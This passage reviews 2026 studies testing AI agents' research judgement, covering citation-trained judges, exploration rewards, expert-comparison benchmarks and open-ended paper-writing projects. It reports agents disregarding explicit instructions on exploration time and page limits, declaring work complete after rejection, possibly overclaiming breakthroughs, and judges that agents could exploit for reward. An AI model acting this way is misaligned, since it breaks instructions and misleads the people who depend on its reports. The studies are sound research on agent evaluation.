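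Repeated checks by the same model help only with errors it can sometimes detect. Suppose that a model never raises a false alarm and that half of its proofs are right, 47.5% contain a flaw that each check has a 10% chance of catching, and 2.5% contain a flaw it can never detect. After 64 checks, nearly all the proofs with detectable flaws have been rejected, and a proof that passed every check is about 95% likely to be right. Another thousand checks would not raise that figure noticeably. Under DeepSeek's automatic procedure, the proofs with undetectable flaws would also get a score of 1 and become training data, which would train the verifier to keep approving them. Occasional marking by mathematicians could interrupt this, because they miss different errors.

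James Watson's mistaken model of DNA lasted only a day because the chemist who shared his office knew that his textbook was wrong. A second language model is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because models from different companies are trained on many of the same papers and may repeat the same textbook error. Some errors also come from details that the text omits. If the water in a microbiologist's building is feeding her bacteria and her notebook records only "water", a model that reads the notebook can suggest testing the supply but can't determine whether the water is the cause.

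## Tests of research judgement in AI agents

A critic helps a research agent only if the critic can tell good work from bad and the agent changes what it does in response. Developers have started to train critics specifically for research. In the second half of 2026, several groups tested how well agents choose ideas, design experiments and decide when to give up.

### Citations as a reward

Citations are a plentiful record of what researchers found useful. Reinforcement learning from community feedback, a method from March 2026, uses this record to train a language model to judge research. The model learns from about 700,000 pairs of papers, each with one paper that has more citations than the other. This judge then provides the reward for training a second model that proposes ideas. The judge did better than strong general-purpose models, and its judgement carried over to papers from later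 years and to fields that were not in its training data. The second model's ideas scored higher for potential impact than those of other models.

The judge acquires its taste from the successes of a whole field, much as McAllister thought scientists do. But citations measure attention, and a paper can attract attention because its authors are famous, its topic is fashionable or its mistakes need correcting. Citations also accumulate only after the work is published. If a judge reads abstracts that include the results, it may learn to recognise impressive results instead of ideas likely to lead to them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that most tests of research judgement are retrospective in this way, while a researcher has to choose an experiment before she knows how it will turn out.

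The published record also leaves out failures. Suppose 100 groups try a risky idea, three publish influential papers about it, and the other 97 publish nothing. A judge trained on papers is trained on three successes and no failures, so it will overrate similar ideas. A model that gets its rewards from this judge will then learn to propose them.

### Rewards for exploration

Scientists sometimes call the loose, intuitive search for ideas "night science", and the orderly testing of ideas "day science". In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained two small versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to do more night science. The agent starts with the title of a US National Science Foundation grant and takes up to five actions to produce a research proposal. It can search the literature, simulate a debate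 with other researchers, or reverse an assumption. It also chooses how adventurous each action should be. A cautious search uses the main terms of the title, while the most adventurous looks at distant fields.

A reward pipeline with GPT-4.1 as the judge then scores the proposal:

reward = (novelty + feasibility + relevance)/3.

Novelty and relevance are averages over the ideas in the proposal, but feasibility is the lowest score of any phase. Suppose a proposal has two phases. Their ideas average 0.7 for novelty and 0.9 for relevance, and their plans score 0.8 and 0.2 for feasibility. Only the lower feasibility score counts, so the reward is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6.

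The main models received only this final reward. Kargupta and colleagues also explored a version in which half the reward comes from scoring each action for exploration (whether it opened a new direction) and contribution (how much it added to the finished proposal). Scoring contribution is close to the review that Karpathy found missing from training on outcomes. However, an action that scores 1 for exploration and 0 for contribution counts as much as one that scores 0.5 for both, so the agent can still be rewarded for useless detours.

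The trained model covered 27.8% more research directions and 14.9% more types of contribution than the original model. Its proposals improved by up to 32 percentage points on predicted impact and by 66.2 points on originality. Raising the original model's temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, did not have the same effect, so training had done more than make its choices more random. These scores are for written proposals, so they can't show whether the research would have worked.

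### Judges compared with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs about which they felt strongly. An individual expert would agree with the researchers' final preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest, which is no better than guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so even the 60% may be only slightly better than chance.

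In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no opportunity to discuss their judgements. A reply confirmed this and said that the researchers' own agreement had been no better than chance before they discussed theirs. The comparison may therefore be unfair to the models. The researchers' low initial agreement also suggests that an expert's private sense of an idea's promise is a weak signal, and that some of what people call taste comes from colleagues who can explain why an idea won't work.

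Judgements of novelty have a similar weakness. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can greatly change a model's verdict. An agent in training could learn to exploit differences that have nothing to do with novelty. Even expert ratings of a proposal can mislead. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which experts rated models' ideas above human ones, but the gap narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out.

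A judge needs less taste if it has something to compare the work with. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (inherent, 2026) describes how the company trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, to reproduce figures from scientific papers without seeing the originals. A model judge scored Faraday's work against a separate rubric for each task, much as Goel and colleagues graded research plans. The judge also assigned credit to individual turns, and the company averaged several of its verdicts to reduce noise.

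Faraday directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Together they reproduced figures better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 did alone, so training seems to have made Faraday better at directing the work. Inherent says Faraday learned to value discoveries intrinsically, since it makes progress without any reward during the test. But these are the company's own results, and someone had already chosen each question and found that it had an answer.

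### A fixed problem with a quick score

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test covers the last two. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the programs. Nobody tells the coding agent whether it works for a person or a model. After each experiment, the researcher reads a report and a score on validation data, then plans the next one. Hidden test data determines the final result.

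The eight tasks come from AI research and include preparing training data and predicting human preferences. The researchers also published an example task that they did not use. Its goal is to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine as well as possible. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful processor for AI work, and 120 hours in total.

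The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, then worked under the same limits as the models and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

If s is the final score of whichever did worse, the model or the expert, then

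compute multiplier = (expert's hours to reach s)/(model's hours to reach s).

A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The researchers tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times on each task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
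| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

The best model therefore did as well as the best expert with less than half the computing time. An attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because results on individual tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

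The final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' scores. The two trends can differ because progress usually slows during a run, so a modest lead in score can save a lot of computing time. Suppose an expert's score grows with the logarithm of computing time for 40 hours. A model that scores 20% higher at every point reaches the expert's final score after 21.6 hours, so its multiplier is 1.85.

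In the strongest human attempts, researchers first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for deciding whether an unexpectedly good result was a discovery or luck.

### Improving a metric and doing research

An agent that sees a score after every experiment can get far by trying things and keeping whatever works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to fixed-metric tests in general. They argue that an agent can't work by improving a score when it has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed.

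Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They had a model sort 540 official submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The strongest submissions mostly tuned, combined or adapted known methods. But the human submissions had no new components either. About 72% combined existing components, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a component substantially. The lack of invention may be due more to the tasks, or the 40-hour limit, than to the models.

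To see how much the score mattered, the researchers removed it from four tasks. The models no longer had validation data and didn't know how their work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had seen the scores, so the lower figures underestimate how the models would compare with people who also worked without them.

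In almost all of these runs, the models built their own tests to replace the missing feedback. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data might contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the real scores poorly. How well such a test works depends on how well the agent guesses what the final evaluation will reward.

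### Predictions before an experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a signal that comes before the result. They gave models the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in a run and asked them to predict the score of another one. The test covered 1,173 experiments. They divided each prediction's error by the average change between earlier scores, so if scores had changed by 0.02 on average, a prediction that missed by 0.01 had an error of 0.5.

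Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608. No prediction method could get below about 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. The models' errors were about halfway between these two figures. A researcher who predicts well can skip experiments whose outcomes she already knows. But the models' errors have been falling by only about 0.05 a year, so better prediction probably doesn't explain much of the recent rise in the compute multiplier.

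Prompting a model to use its predictions may help. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the standard version, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. It also read more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

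### Proposals compared with later papers

A test with fixed problems can't show whether a model would choose good problems itself. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with about 11,600 papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

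One comparison was based on the papers that each document cites. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a published paper cites 30, and they have 10 in common, their similarity is 10/(20 + 30 − 10), or 0.25. The other comparison was based on ideas. A language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The summaries were then compared in a separate step to see which headings agreed.

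Rarer matches get more weight. If a fraction p of human papers match a similar human paper under one heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂ p. Suppose 80% match on the type of contribution, a quarter on the problem, a quarter on the motivation, one in 16 on the approach and one in 32 on the plan. The weights are then about 0.3, 2, 2, 4 and 5. If the proposals match a paper's type, problem and motivation but not its approach or plan, they cover about 32% of the paper's total weight.

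Even human papers shared only 10.5% to 13.9% of their ideas with one another when compared in this way, depending on the area. The agents reached about 18% of that human level on ideas and 26% on citations. They matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Neither giving the agents a map of the field nor using up to 17 times as many proposals came close to closing the gap.

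A proposal that matches no later paper isn't necessarily bad, because the agent may have seen an opportunity that everyone else missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The proposals were weakest on expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so most of the unmatched ideas were probably poor. But expected success is a forecast, and experts may underrate an approach that nobody has tried.

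An older model scored higher than a newer one on this measure in the field of machine learning systems. When agents could see one another's work, proposals by Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched 6.0% of the ideas in human papers. Proposals by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released more than a year later, matched 2.3% under the same conditions. The human level was 13.6%. Llama 4 Scout is unlikely to have better research taste than the newer model. Its proposals may have been more general, which would make them easier to match.

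The comparison also favours people. Researchers usually develop, test and sometimes replace their first idea before they publish, so published papers present the ideas that held up. The agents' proposals had not been through this process. A fairer test would give researchers the same literature and compare their first ideas with the agents'.

### Rediscovering a published technique

InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures how well an idea works in practice. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye report that agents had to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of its performance gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth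 of processor time.

The agents could measure their progress here, but measurement couldn't give them the new method they had to think of. However, the result comes from a single technique, which became a paper because it worked, and most researchers trying to invent a training method would presumably also fall short of it. Owen and Bye warn in their article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". If so, an agent's announcement of a breakthrough would be poor evidence that it has made one.

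### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole project. They worked with researchers whose two unpublished papers were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the papers' findings were not public, the agents could not look them up. The agents received the main question of each paper and had to write a paper answering it. The original authors graded the results.

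One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, along with rented processors and web access.

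The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. The experts found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. This suggests that the gap Zhong and colleagues measured may come partly from what researchers do with an idea after they have it.

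The agents then tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped a hypothesis when its results were disappointing. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and spent most of the remaining time documenting that claim.

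The experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments badly motivated and the writing hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

The agents had received much of this criticism already. One of their helpers, a separate copy of the model, read only the finished paper and the conference's review form. Its final reviews overlapped with those of the experts:

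| Project | Expert's criticism | Agent's own review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic and not wordiness |
| Tables | A few failures don't prove a general claim | Failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage |
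| Tables | There is no original positive contribution | The paper mostly confirms what people already expected |

Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, though they also made some larger changes. The agent studying personas ran stronger experiments that a reviewer had asked for, one of which overturned its main claim, and tried a new method on the last day. But neither agent dropped its project and returned to exploration while it still had most of its time. Each finished with more than half of its model-use budget unspent.

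### A warning and a change of plan

The reviews were part of the problem. They listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The reviews were also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues add that both papers were bad, so their study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

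Even an accurate review of a draft isn't enough for an agent to decide whether to keep working on it or start again. Suppose an agent has 100 hours left, and further polishing will give its draft a 5% chance of acceptance. It should start again if a fresh approach has a 15% chance, but carry on if that chance is 2%. The review supplies only the 5%, so the agent has to estimate the other number itself, which requires some idea of what it could achieve in 100 hours. The agents were poor at this. One declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

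A doctoral student with a failing project faces the same comparison. Her unease is a sign that something is wrong, but whether she should drop the project depends on what else she could do with the year. She also has a supervisor who can insist that she stop.

Besides lacking this estimate, the agents ignored plain instructions. Kirgis and colleagues had told them how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how many pages to write. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration but later disregarded them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. A better critic would not have helped in these cases, because the signal was already clear and the response was easy. Like Damasio's patient Elliot, the agents could describe what was wrong but did not act on it.

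The group's members disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The task may also have contributed, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed. A negative result was one way to meet that requirement.

The study covered only two projects, and the experts knew that an AI had written the papers. In their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. They would like people who disagree with them to help run future tests. A reader of the essay pointed out that the study tested the surrounding software as well as the model, since that software affects how an agent keeps track of goals and budgets.

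To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. Its own reviews again recommended rejection, and it again produced no new contribution.

### Why the results differ

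The four main tests left different choices to the agent, and they covered different models:

| Test | Agent's choice | Feedback during the work | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Experiments on a set problem | A score after each experiment | 20, up to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Best model ahead of the experts |
| Owen and Bye | A new technique | Results of its own experiments | Recent frontier models | 15% of the human gain |
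| Kirgis and colleagues | Methods for a set question | Reviews by AI | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Two papers rejected |
| Zhong and colleagues | Problem and approach | None from experiments | Six, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% of the human level on ideas |

Newer models might do better on the open projects. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5, and several of the models that Zhong and colleagues used are small and cheap. But the age of the models can't explain the whole difference between the open projects and set problems with a score. Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best experts on the set problems in one test, and in another it wrote both of the papers that experts rejected.

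Jaffe and Sherburn's design takes several decisions away from the agent. The problem comes with a definition of success, each run continues until a budget runs out, and a bad experiment gets a bad score within hours. An agent that would otherwise have stopped early or defended a failing approach gets frequent reasons not to. In the open projects, the agent had to come up with those reasons itself and act on them.

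The agents that did well on set problems received dense feedback from outside, and their efficiency seemed to fall by about half when the researchers removed it, so their results are not evidence that little reward is enough. The rejected papers show that producing evaluations is not the same as having a useful value function, which would also rank the alternatives and change what the agent does next. The rejections don't show that agents lack internal signals, since the agents produced many pages of fair criticism.

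*rTaste* (2026) could help to assess an agent's choice of question without a long wait for the result. An agent reads a paper, chooses its own question and writes a plan before anyone runs the experiment. A separate model then builds the experiment, with a limit of 45 minutes on one processor. The review covers how obvious the idea would be to researchers who know the field, and an elaborate design earns no extra credit for originality. Such small experiments can't test whether an agent would abandon a project after months of work.

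The difference between the tests also matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model of AI progress, the probability that improvements in research taste alone would keep accelerating that progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments, but their test measures only experiment design. In the comparison with later papers, the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones did.
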